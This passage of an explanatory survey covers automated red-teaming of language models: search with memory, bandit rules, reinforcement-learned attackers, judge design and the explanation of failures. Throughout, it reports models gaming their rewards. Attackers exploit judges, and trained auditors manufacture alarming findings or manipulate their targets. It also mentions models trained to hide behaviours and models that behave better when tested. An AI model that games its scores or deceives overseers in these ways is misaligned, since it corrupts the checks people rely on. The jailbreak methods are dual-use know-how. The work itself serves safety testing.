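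The grid keeps each winner and discards the prompts it replaced. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) added to each cell a memory of its last three winning prompts, each with a short critique by another language model. The attacker reads these before it writes the next version. On a Llama 2 model, 74% of the cells ended with a successful prompt, compared with 54% when the team ran Rainbow Teaming themselves. More than half of the gain came from two of the eleven subject categories, specialised advice and privacy.

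More memory did not always raise the success rate. After 1,000 rounds, the rate was 62% with two remembered prompts, 65% with three and 49% with four, a drop that Toh and colleagues don't explain. They also couldn't reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming figures, which they attribute mainly to using an attacker model one-tenth the size. Their result therefore shows that memory helps a small attacker model, and a larger one might need it less.

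These methods are now outdated as complete systems, and the language models they tested are several generations old. But newer systems still use parts of these methods, including the similarity check and the preference for neglected categories.

### Remembering which strategies worked

A *strategy* is a general way of rewriting prompts. Testers can apply it to any subject, whereas a stored prompt is tied to its own, so a record of which strategies worked is easier to reuse than a collection of prompts.

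*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps such a record in three parts. A long-term store holds earlier test prompts and the strategies used on them. A table tracks each strategy's success rate, cost and number of uses. A short-term list shows what the system has already tried on the current prompt. For each new test prompt, the system uses embeddings to find similar earlier ones. A language model then reads these matches, the table and the list, picks a strategy and explains its choice.

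The team tested this on GPT-4o with 240 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The system succeeded on 12% of the prompts when it chose strategies at random, 43% when a language model chose them without the memory, and 69% when the model had the memory. Letting a model choose therefore added 31 percentage points, more than the 26 added by the memory. The memory also reduced the average number of model calls per prompt from 24 to 16.

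A second program in AutoRedTeamer reads recent research papers, writes code for the strategies they describe, and revises any that succeed less than 30% of the time in a trial. With these strategies added, the system succeeded on 82% of the prompts against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 75% using only human-written strategies. The trial prompts also came from HarmBench, so the trial may have favoured strategies that suit that collection. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may overfit to one model or one way of testing, and that this could create "a false sense of security".

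### Exploring and exploiting

A search that learns from its results has to divide its attempts between areas where it has already found failures and areas it has barely tested. Statisticians call the first *exploiting* and the second *exploring*, and they study the choice as a "bandit problem", named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. A gambler who sticks with the first machine that pays may miss a better one, but testing other machines uses up coins that could have gone into the best one known.

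AutoRedTeamer lets a language model choose the next prompt, whereas *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit rule. *PROBELLM* looks for ordinary errors, such as wrong facts and faulty reasoning, and uses only questions whose answers it can check. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run code to find the right answer and compare it with the target's. This removes much of the uncertainty about the judge, but it excludes failures that can't be found by comparison with a single right answer, such as a reply that is correct but too slow to recommend an ambulance.

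ProbeLLM arranges its questions in two trees, in which each new question branches off from an earlier one. In the tree for broad search, the software groups the questions asked so far by their embeddings, shows the question writer a typical one from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. In the tree for local search, the writer keeps the topic and changes details such as names or quantities. For the pharmacy, a broad step might go from children's doses to insulin storage, and a local step from a boy who weighs 31 pounds to a girl who weighs 40.

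To decide where to add the next question, the search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

failure rate + b × √(ln(parent visits) / own visits).

A visit is one new question that the system generates from that point in the tree, or any point below it, and puts to the target. The failure rate is the share of those questions that the target got wrong. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits. It shrinks as a branch gets more visits and grows slowly as other branches are visited instead. The tester sets *b*, and a higher value makes the system explore more.

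Suppose the parent has had 20 visits. Branch A produced 4 failures in 10 visits, branch B produced none in 2, and the other 8 visits went to other branches.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 4 in 10 | 0 in 2 |
| Value at b = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Value at b = 1 | 0.95 | 1.22 |

At *b* = 0.5 the search goes back to A, where it has already found failures. At *b* = 1 it tries B again, which is reasonable because two correct answers are very little evidence. If B had the same 40% failure rate as A, the target would still get the first two questions right 36% of the time. The search doesn't get stuck on B either. If the next two questions there also produce no failure, B's value falls to 0.88 while A's rises to 0.96, and the search returns to A.

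The search also chooses between the two trees as it runs, so the share of attempts each tree gets depends on the target model. When it started from MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, it used 66% of its attempts for local search against Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The rule's weakness is that it counts failures without regard to whether they belong to the same failure mode. Huang and colleagues want to find many failure modes, with enough cases to confirm each. They express this aim by crediting each mode for its cases only up to a limit. With a limit of five, 100 failures caused by pounds would be worth 5, and 20 failure modes with five cases each would be worth 100. They say this aim is hard to pursue directly, and the formula above doesn't include it. A branch full of questions about pounds therefore keeps its high value long after the developer has understood the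 problem. The broad tree helps counter this, but the system sorts its failures into modes only after the search.

### Predicting which combinations are worth trying

A rule based on visits gives little guidance about unvisited branches, which matters when there are far more options than attempts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank Capital One, uses a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for presenting them. Combining one request with one tactic gives about 672 million possible instructions for the attacker model. A run of 10,000 attempts can try about one in 67,000 of them.

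The system uses a *contextual bandit*, a program that predicts how well an option will do from its features. A success therefore raises the predictions for similar options that the system has never tried. In each round, the software draws 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. It represents each request and each tactic with ten numbers, reduced from a longer embedding, so each combination becomes a list of 20. A small neural network with 2,201 weights uses the list to predict how likely the combination is to succeed, and the software calculates how uncertain that prediction is. The software then chooses one combination, the attacker model writes a prompt from it, the target answers, and a classifier judges the answer. Before the next round, the software adjusts the network's weights to fit that judgment.

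The software chooses among the 500 combinations by Thompson sampling. For each one, it draws a random score from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, which is wider when the prediction is less certain, and it picks the combination with the highest score. Suppose the network predicts 0.40 for one combination with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.20 for another with a standard deviation of 0.20. The second will draw the higher score about one time in six, so the software will still try it occasionally. If further attempts on similar combinations confirm the 0.20 and shrink its standard deviation to 0.05, it will draw the higher score only about once in 400 times.

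Once a combination succeeds, the software never uses it again, so the network can't raise its success rate by repeating it and has to learn what the successful combinations have in common. The embeddings help a great deal with this. When the team switched to embeddings from a model that hadn't learned to place texts with similar meanings close together, the network learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate.

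Zymet and colleagues compared random combination with two other settings, one with wide bell curves, which favour exploring, and one with narrow curves, which favour exploiting. The rates below are shares of 10,000 attempts.

| Target model | Random | More exploring | More exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

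The exploiting setting, in the right-hand column, has the higher success rate. Against Llama 3 70B, however, its 4,500 successes came from only 1,052 different requests, an average of more than four successes per request. The exploring setting succeeded 1,552 times with 1,321 different requests, so a developer who wants to know how many kinds of request get through would learn more from it. The team suggests that the exploiting setting suits someone who wants to find the main weaknesses quickly.

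The network's learning also transferred to other models. After training on Mistral 7B, and with no further training, it succeeded in 18.4% of attempts against Llama 3 70B with the exploring setting and 25.4% with the exploiting one, compared with 8.8% for random combination. A tester could therefore do some of the training on a cheaper model.

Most of the compute goes to the attacker, target and classifier, and almost none to the network. Together, the four used ten GPUs for 10 to 12 hours in each run against Llama 3 70B, or 100 to 120 GPU-hours. Random combination took about as long, so the learning added little time.

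A bigger concern is that one classifier, Llama Guard 2, supplied every verdict the network learned from and also produced the rates in the table, so its false alarms could mislead the search and inflate the results. The team acknowledges that the classifier may have missed harmful responses as well as raised false alarms. They also tested the trained system on HarmBench with a different classifier, and it succeeded on 93.4% of the items against Llama 3 70B. That figure isn't comparable with the rates in the table because it counts an item as a success if any of up to 150 attempts worked. The figures for competing methods came from an earlier paper.

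### Rewriting the search program

In most of these methods, people decided in advance how the search would work, for example that it would use a grid or consider 500 candidates. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) let a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, change such decisions. The agent was Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent may edit one file, which contains the whole strategy: the instructions for the model that writes the prompts, how often to use each technique, and which target gets which prompts. The agent can't change the separate program that runs the targets and calculates the score. If it could edit the judges, it might raise its score without finding any failures. In each cycle, the agent reads the latest results, writes down a guess explaining them, and edits the file to test the guess. The new version then runs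 for five minutes. The agent keeps the edit if the score has gone up and otherwise restores the old version. Either way, it records what it learned in a notebook for later use.

The score is

0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage),

where each part runs from 0 to 1. Novelty is the share of prompts that don't closely resemble any from the last three cycles. The two kinds of coverage measure how many categories of harm and how many target models the search has succeeded against. Suppose an edit raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.60, but diversity falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and novelty from 0.80 to 0.40. The edit gains 0.06 and loses 0.07, so the agent undoes it. Novelty has a short memory, however, and an idea that the search drops for three cycles will count as new when it comes back.

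The agent can't learn what went wrong from a single number, so it also gets success rates for each technique and target, and notes on individual attempts with sample answers and the judges' reasons. If the pharmacy's score fell after an edit, the notes might show that the new prompts gave the child's weight in both pounds and kilograms, so the chatbot no longer had to convert anything. The agent could then correct that detail and keep the rest of the edit.

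Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to rewrite the program helps by running three versions against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. In the first, the agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. In the second, it could also write new techniques and revise the general instructions. In the third, it could edit the file without restriction. Over the last 13 cycles, their average success rates per attempt were 46%, 64% and 79%. The best single cycles of the second and third versions were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so the main benefit of full freedom was that success rates stayed high for longer. In the second version, diversity stayed at about 0.40 however many techniques the agent added, and each new technique produced fresh-looking prompts for only a cycle or two. The comparison used a single target, so the gaps may differ for other models.

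Stronger targets were much harder to attack. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the human-supplied techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent eventually invented two others that produced 97% of all the successes in that run. When the team sent the successful prompts to GPT-5.4 again, only about 29% worked on a given try, although the overall rate hardly changed between tests. A search that records a prompt as a success after one bad answer is therefore learning partly from chance results. It would do better to repeat a promising prompt a few times before building on it.

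The first version of the judges' instructions did not distinguish discussing a harmful subject from helping with harm. The team compared the majority vote of three model judges with human labels on 1,100 answers and found that about a third of the flagged answers were false alarms. New instructions cut this to about 9%. The judges accounted for more than half of the $116 that the two main runs cost.

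### Prompts that depend on context

The right answer to a question can depend on who asks it, what the product is for and what the chatbot has already said. A prompt is *context-specific* when its verdict depends on such facts. Suppose a parent tells a pharmacy's chatbot a boy's weight and then asks, "How much can he have?" A good answer gives a dose. But if the chatbot told the parent an hour ago to give 210 milligrams, it should now say to wait. If the pharmacy has instructed the chatbot to discuss only medicines for adults, it should refer the parent to a pharmacist.

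Samvelyan and colleagues measured the effect of a product's instructions by running the same search against the same Llama 2 model with and without a standing instruction that stressed safety. GPT-4 judged that 92% of the stored prompts succeeded without the instruction and 29% with it. But the instruction also made the model refuse some harmless questions. Testing the model without the instruction would therefore have overstated how often attacks succeed against a product that uses it, and understated how often that product refuses harmless questions.

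*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) starts from personas, short descriptions of imaginary people that other researchers had generated from web text. The attacker model writes a request from each person's point of view. The team argues that seed prompts limit variety, because rewritten prompts stay close to the originals. A nurse, a builder and a factory manager will raise different subjects without any seed.

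To save on queries, the team first tested a small batch of prompts on six target models and gave each prompt a point for every model that answered harmfully. They then trained a verifier model to predict this score from the prompt alone. The system keeps prompts with a predicted score of 5 or 6 and sends the rest back to the attacker for rewriting. One round of rewriting raised only 618 of 50,000 prompts with a score of zero to 5 or 6.

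The 820 prompts with the top score also worked on larger models not used in the search, drawing harmful answers from GPT-4o in 82% of cases and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 44%. When asked only whether each prompt might lead to an unsafe answer, GPT-4o classified 70% of them as risky. It therefore gave harmful answers to at least half of the prompts even though it could identify them as risky. Diao and colleagues think the professional setting made these requests look routine.

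Healthcare was the largest field among the successful personas, at 21%, followed by construction at 19%. The share depends partly on how many healthcare workers were in the collection, so it doesn't show that models fail more often on medical questions. But it does show that a search based on roles can reach medicine without anyone directing it there. A hospital could use the same method with its own staff and patients as the personas, and look for wrong doses instead of harmful requests.

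If context affects the verdict, a tester should store the persona, the product's instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation with every attempt. When the pharmacy changes its chatbot's instructions, the old verdicts are out of date, and the search will be learning from them until someone repeats those attempts.

### When a search narrows too soon

A search that learns is supposed to narrow, but it narrows too soon if it drops other areas before enough tests have shown that they contain fewer failures. This can easily happen by chance. If a chatbot gets 10% of questions about ibuprofen wrong, ten such questions will produce no failures about 35% of the time, and a search weighted towards exploitation may never return to that topic.

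A tester can't detect the problem from the success rate, which usually rises as the search narrows. The number of different prompts is more informative, as the BLOOM run shows, and so is the number of seeds or requests behind the successes. The tester can also compare successes from early and late in the run. In the experiments by Zymet and colleagues, successful prompts grew more alike over time under the exploiting setting but not under the exploring one.

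Counting attempts in each category, as well as failures, is important because a category with no failures may be one where the target is safe or one where the search made few attempts. The attacker model may also be bad at writing prompts of that kind, or refuse to write them. In the Ruby Teaming experiment, one of the eleven categories had no successful attacks under either method, and the success rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

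The most direct way to check whether a run narrowed too soon is to do a second run with different seeds or a different attacker model. If the second run finds failures that the first missed, the first narrowed too soon. Changing the attacker is probably the stronger test, because much of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' results came from the choice of attacker.

Suppose the pharmacy's record shows 400 failures in 1,000 attempts. Of those failures, 380 involve pounds, and only six of the 1,000 attempts were about ibuprofen. The tester has more than enough evidence about pounds and almost none about ibuprofen, so the next few hundred attempts should leave pounds out.

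## Training the attacker model by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, whereas a search that stores prompts or strategies changes only what the model reads. The attacker writes prompts, and a judge scores the target's answers. The training software then adjusts the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make prompts that lead to high scores more likely. After many rounds, the attacker can write effective prompts without examples in its instructions.

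### One round of training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes a typical round in detail. The attacker, an open model with 14 billion parameters, receives 96 harmful requests and writes 16 prompts for each. A smaller open model answers all 1,536 prompts, and a classifier scores each answer 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The software then compares each prompt with the others written for the same request:

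advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose 4 of the 16 prompts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful prompt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Training makes the successful prompts more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one prompt succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

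Each of Tava's three runs repeated this 24 times and used 36,864 prompts. The median success rate rose from about 4% in the first three rounds to 40% in the last three.

This method works poorly when failures are rare. If a target fails once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain no failures 98% of the time. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk by the research group Transluce, describes a partial remedy that uses samples from a second model to calculate a lower bound on the target's probability of failing. This bound can rise a little with each improvement in the prompt, whereas a pass-or-fail score stays at zero until the target fails.

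### Why the attacker repeats itself

Reinforcement learning also produced the 2022 attacker that kept asking about invisibility. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for such repetition: once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, it can keep its score high by reusing them, and the score doesn't reward it for looking for others.

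Tava measured the effect by comparing the embeddings of prompts written for the same request. By the end of the three runs, the average distance between these embeddings had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value. In two runs it had first risen well above the starting value, so an early check would have shown no problem.

A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), found that the successful prompts were more alike than the full set in all 72 rounds of the earlier runs, so every round pushed the attacker towards a narrower group of prompts. In a new run against an unchanging target, between 80% and 92% of the prompts eventually began with the same four words. Prompts with that opening succeeded about 60% of the time late in the run, compared with 47% for prompts with other openings. The attacker had therefore largely stopped using methods that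 worked nearly as well.

Retraining the target between rounds delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. Halving the size of the attacker's learning steps preserved more variety, partly because the attacker also learned more slowly. Tava ran each of these settings only once, so the differences between them are uncertain.

### Adding a reward for novelty

The usual remedy is to change the score:

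reward = failure score + *w* × novelty − penalty for unnatural text.

The failure score is the judge's rating, here from 0 to 1, of how badly the target failed. Novelty measures how little the prompt resembles earlier ones, and *w* is a weight that the tester chooses. The penalty grows as the attacker's writing becomes less like the original language model's, which discourages the attacker from using gibberish to score higher on novelty.

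Suppose the pharmacy's attacker can either repeat a question about pounds or ask a new question about insulin. The repeated question scores 0.9 for failure and 0.05 for novelty, while the new one scores 0.6 for failure and 0.7 for novelty. The penalties are equal, so they don't affect the choice.

| | Repeated question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at *w* = 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| Reward at *w* = 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

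The new question gets the higher reward only if *w* is above about 0.46. Too high a weight causes the opposite problem. At *w* = 2, a completely new question that scores 0.1 for failure gets a reward of 2.1, compared with 2.0 for the question about insulin. The attacker would then learn to write novel questions that the chatbot answers well. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that testers have to tune the weight and that the best value may depend on the model or task.

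Their own version measures a prompt's novelty by how few word sequences it shares with earlier prompts and how much its embedding differs from theirs. It also rewards randomness in the attacker's writing. They trained GPT-2, a model with only 137 million parameters, to attack several small targets. When the task was to add a few words to a film review so that the target would continue it offensively, the new reward produced about as many failures as plain reinforcement learning, with much more variety. Against models trained to follow instructions, it produced both more failures and more variety. Making the attacker's choices more random, without the new reward, added some variety, but far less.

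Hong and colleagues then attacked a Llama 2 chatbot that had produced no toxic answers in its developer's published test, and reported 196 prompts that produced toxic answers. The four examples they highlight are unconvincing because the classifier gave the answers toxicity scores between 51% and 94%, but they were silly rather than abusive. One told the user that college football was "not a real or possible activity". In these cases, the attacker had found classifier errors, and the count of 196 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the others were similar errors.

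*DiveR-CT* (2024), a follow-up to this work, reports that novelty rewards based on earlier prompts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. This is probably because one more repetition hardly changes a prompt's average similarity to thousands of earlier ones.

### Giving the attacker many goals

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI sought variety before training began by having a language model write thousands of specific goals for the attacker. Each goal came with a yes-or-no question for the judge. For the pharmacy, one goal might be to get a wrong dose of ibuprofen, and the question would be whether the answer recommends more than the reference book allows.

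The attacker then made several attempts at each goal, five during training and ten in the final test. From the second attempt on, it received a higher reward for prompts that differed more from the most similar earlier attempt at the same goal. To encourage different approaches, the full version of the method compared the prompts' embeddings after removing the part that reflected the goal. The team treated what was left as style.

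They also multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them:

reward = success × similarity to the example × style diversity × brevity.

The similarity term kept the first attempt close to an example written for that goal, and the diversity term applied to the later attempts. Because the reward terms are multiplied, a prompt that causes no failure gets no reward, however novel it is. The team rewarded brevity because the attacker could otherwise raise its diversity score by adding irrelevant text, and because ordinary users are more likely to write short prompts.

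The trained attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5, and their target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the table, success is the share of attempts judged unsafe, and style diversity is the average distance between prompts after removing the goal.

| Method | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.21 | 69% |
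| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.48 | 79% |

The last method was somewhat less successful than plain reinforcement learning but produced nearly ten times the variety. However, only 3% of attempts by the attackers trained over several steps were judged to have made the target do the specific thing requested, compared with 15% for the one-attempt version. The success score averaged the goal's own judge with a general safety classifier, so an attacker could get half of the score by satisfying only the classifier, which was easier. This problem did not arise in a second experiment, which hid irrelevant instructions in text that the target read and used only the goal's own judge. There the full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% without training.

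Results varied considerably between runs. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can succeed by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. They also noticed that prompts from the novelty method looked very similar to a human reader even when the diversity score was fairly high.

### Measuring variety in strategies

Later work has mostly tried to fix that last problem. Two prompts can have distant embeddings because they are about different subjects, even if the attacker used the same trick in both. *CoFiBreak* (2026) therefore gives separate rewards for using different strategies and for varying the content in ways that don't depend on the subject. It found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful detailed strategies as the best competing method. Its list of strategies is fixed, so it can't reward any strategy not on the list.

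*PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers could earn ordinary diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their coverage of unseen attacks stopped improving during training. It therefore uses a dictionary of strategies that is updated as the attacker learns, so that a strategy stops earning the reward once it is no longer new.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of maximising the reward. If only two prompts were possible, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker would write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, whereas ordinary training would push it towards writing the first every time. *DiveR-CT* had already objected to this family of methods that matching probabilities gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds of prompt it has never found. The objection seems fair, since an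 attacker that has never written a prompt about insulin, for example, has received no reward for such prompts to match.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, relied mainly on varied instructions, as the OpenAI team had, and gave an 8-billion-parameter attacker about 36,000 of them. Adding a diversity reward improved some runs but made others collapse and produce very poor attackers. Even without it, the trained attackers' successful prompts were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

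### Attackers that exploit the judge

In an earlier experiment, Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a simple program as the judge. These attackers wrote simpler prompts and exploited the judge more often. For example, one goal was to make the target print control codes, which can interfere with a computer terminal. The judge accepted any such code, so an attacker could succeed by asking for highlighted text. When the team used many goals with separate criteria for each, they found no significant examples of attackers exploiting the judge.

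Search without training has the same weakness. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour, used automated searches to look for prompts that would trigger particular behaviours in six open models. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. To fix such errors, people read and labelled the answers that the search had found, and a language model revised the judge's criteria wherever the judge had disagreed with the labels. The team repeated this until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the labels.

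### Training an auditor that doesn't raise false alarms

Rosu and Wang (2026) encountered this problem in a more complicated setting in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. An *alignment auditor* is a language model that questions another model over many turns and reports any concerning behaviour it finds. AI companies increasingly use auditors to examine new models before release. Because an auditor writes up its conclusions, it can report problems that don't exist as well as miss real ones.

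The study, which Anthropic published in October 2026, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models. It began with two simple rewards. The first scored how concerning an investigation's findings were, using a measure from Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. Its targets were ordinary released models. The second scored each investigation as a success or a failure, and its targets had secret instructions to behave in some undesirable way.

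Auditors learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. The auditor trained on the concern score often pressed its targets to confess, and the one trained on pass-or-fail scores became aggressive and manipulative. This would be expected if the judge's score depends on how a transcript reads, because a confession made under pressure looks alarming whether or not it is true.

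Rosu and Wang then had the judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. An auditor no longer scored well just because its target was easy, and the judge could see whether one investigation had evidence for something the other only asserted. This reward was harder to exploit. But every target still had a planted problem, so an auditor that always reported a problem would always have been right that one existed. They therefore used targets with nothing planted in them for half of the training, and found this necessary to keep false positives low.

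After three passes through the training data, the best auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model without this training. The auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 during training, slightly above the 13.1 for Opus 4.6, although no part of the reward targeted realism separately. The two models scored about the same on a composite of these measures.

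If the realism score is out of 100 like the others, both auditors still imitate real use poorly. This matters because a target that detects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic (2026) revised Petri in January partly to make its conversations harder to recognise as tests.

The trained auditor also did well on targets from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit to them. Untrained auditors, also running on Haiku 4.5, found the behaviour about half the time in the easiest group of models but less than a quarter of the time in the most heavily hardened group. Tools that helped on the easy models often made no difference on the hard ones or made results worse. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that a deliberately planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident, so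 a high score on these targets is limited evidence that an auditor would find an unplanned fault.

### Training compared with search

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with a search that involves no training. Both methods looked for categories of ordinary questions that often draw bad answers, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the categories, scoring each category on the answers to several questions drawn from it. The second kept a pool of the questions with the worst answers, asked a strong language model what they had in common, and tested related categories. Across seven target models and 12 principles of good behaviour, both methods beat random sampling. The search without training tended to improve faster, especially when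 the number of questions was small. The comparison used the score of the best category found, so it doesn't show which method finds more kinds of failure.

Training can be inexpensive. Tava used a single GPU for each job, and *CoFiBreak* spent about $24 per training run on outside models to judge strategies and diversity, excluding other computing costs. The number of questions put to the target may be a bigger obstacle, since just one of Tava's rounds requires more than 1,000.

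Training an attacker can be worthwhile if the tester reuses it. The NVIDIA team's attacker that did best on its training goals succeeded on them 85% of the time, up from 34% before training. On new goals it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%. The gain on new goals was clearly smaller, but different judges scored the two sets, so the drop from 85% to 29% doesn't precisely measure how much skill failed to transfer. A version trained against a different target did better on the new goals, succeeding 38% of the time. *There are Levels to It* (2025) trained an attacker against an open model with 8 billion parameters, and it also succeeded against larger, closed models. A developer can instead keep training the attacker and target together, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

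Some of the same gains are possible without training. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single untrained auditor found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, partly because it tended to stick to its first ideas. Running many auditors in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

The realism of the prompts depends more on what the attacker is allowed to write than on whether it has been trained. The penalty for unnatural text keeps prompts fluent, but a fluent prompt can still be one that no parent would send to a pharmacy. Rahn and colleagues trained the models that write categories and questions on public collections of real queries, and penalised questions that openly asked for bad behaviour. Both of their methods therefore found failures that a user could plausibly encounter by accident.

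It is harder to see what an attacker has learned through training than through search, because training stores the result in millions or billions of weights that nobody can read directly, while a search leaves a record of the prompts and strategies it tried. Rosu and Wang had a model summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts and then grouped the summaries to find out what their auditors were doing. Their best auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, changing the framing or scenario and comparing the target's answers. Rahn and colleagues avoided most of this work by training a model to write descriptions of categories, which a developer can read and test with new questions.

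A pharmacy with one chatbot should therefore start with a search, which needs fewer questions and leaves a readable record. Training an attacker makes more sense for a company that tests new models every few months and can reuse it, as long as someone regularly reads a sample of its successful prompts.

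## Turning failed answers into explanations developers can use

A search or a trained attacker can produce hundreds of failure cases. To act on them, a developer needs to know what failed, under which conditions, how often, how badly, the probable cause, and how to reproduce it. The testing software stores the prompts, answers and verdicts but not the reasons for the failures, and a developer who gets a reason wrong may repair the wrong thing.

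A tester can explain a failed answer at three levels. The pharmacy chatbot, for example, recommended 465 milligrams of paracetamol for a boy who weighed 31 pounds. One explanation covers only that case: the chatbot treated 31 pounds as 31 kilograms. A broader explanation covers a pattern: it ignores the unit whenever a parent gives a weight in pounds. An explanation of the model's internal workings would describe how the network gets from the word "pounds" in the question to the dose in its answer.

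The level of explanation determines what the developer can repair. If the pharmacy knows about only one case, it can correct only that answer, but if it knows the pattern, it can convert all weights to kilograms before they reach the chatbot. An internal account might lead to the training data behind the problem, but it is the hardest to obtain and check.

### Explaining one failure

One way to save labour is to have a language model explain each failed answer. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, measured how well this works. They collected 297 failures by open models from 12 datasets, on tasks such as translation, school mathematics and biomedical questions, and wrote down what had gone wrong in each. They then gave a language model the question, the reference answer, the failed answer and a note on the scoring, and asked it for the most important problem.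 Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether this explanation matched the one the researchers had written.

The strongest models explained about two thirds of the failures correctly. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters matched the human explanation in 68.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 66.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 65.0%, while a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters did so in 30.7%. These models are now old, so current ones may do better. Accuracy also varied widely by task. GPT-4o correctly explained 94% of the failures in turning pizza orders into a formal code, but only 19% of those in answering questions from lifestyle forums.

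These figures are approximate, because the models the team considered for the matching agreed with a person in only 85–90% of the 50 cases checked. The team also left out failures that had several causes, that they lacked the expertise to judge, or where the reference answer looked wrong, so explaining every failure in a medical chatbot will be harder.

Three kinds of mistake were common in GPT-4o's explanations. Some were illogical. In one case, the scoring rule required the answer to contain the reference answer word for word, and the target failed because it wrote a name in English instead of Russian. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, which could not have affected whether the required phrase appeared. Other explanations were too simple. One biomedical question had two valid readings, and the target and the reference each answered a different one, but GPT-4o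 reported only that the expected term was missing. The third kind was a difference in emphasis. A person wrote that an answer had hit the length limit, while GPT-4o wrote that it was incomplete. Both were right, but only the human explanation identified a setting the developer can change.

The oversimplified explanations probably cause developers the most trouble. They occurred mostly with unexpected problems, such as ambiguous questions and scoring errors, where the target model may have done nothing wrong, so a developer who trusts them may try to fix a model that works.

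A tester could also ask the target to explain itself, but a model's written reasoning is often a justification made up afterwards. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes a partial check in which the target writes out its steps without the final answer, and a second model that hasn't seen the question tries to carry them out. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the second model recovered 98% of the target's correct answers in school mathematics, but only 42% on questions that required facts from several documents. Telling the target to plan before solving barely changed its accuracy on a set of reasoning puzzles, which was 70%, but the second model recovered fewer than half of those correct answers.

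Recovering the answer from the written steps shows that they are sufficient to reach it, but not that the target model followed them. Failing to recover it may only mean that the steps left out a fact. So if the pharmacy's chatbot gives a reason for recommending 465 milligrams, the developer should treat that reason as a guess to test.

### Grouping failures into patterns

Even correct explanations of single cases are of limited use if the developer has to read 400 of them. Chirkova and colleagues condensed theirs into a running list of problem types. For each explanation, a language model decides whether it fits a type already on the list. If it does, the software adds one to that type's count; otherwise, the model adds a new type with a short name and a one- or two-sentence description. The finished list is a report of what went wrong and how often.

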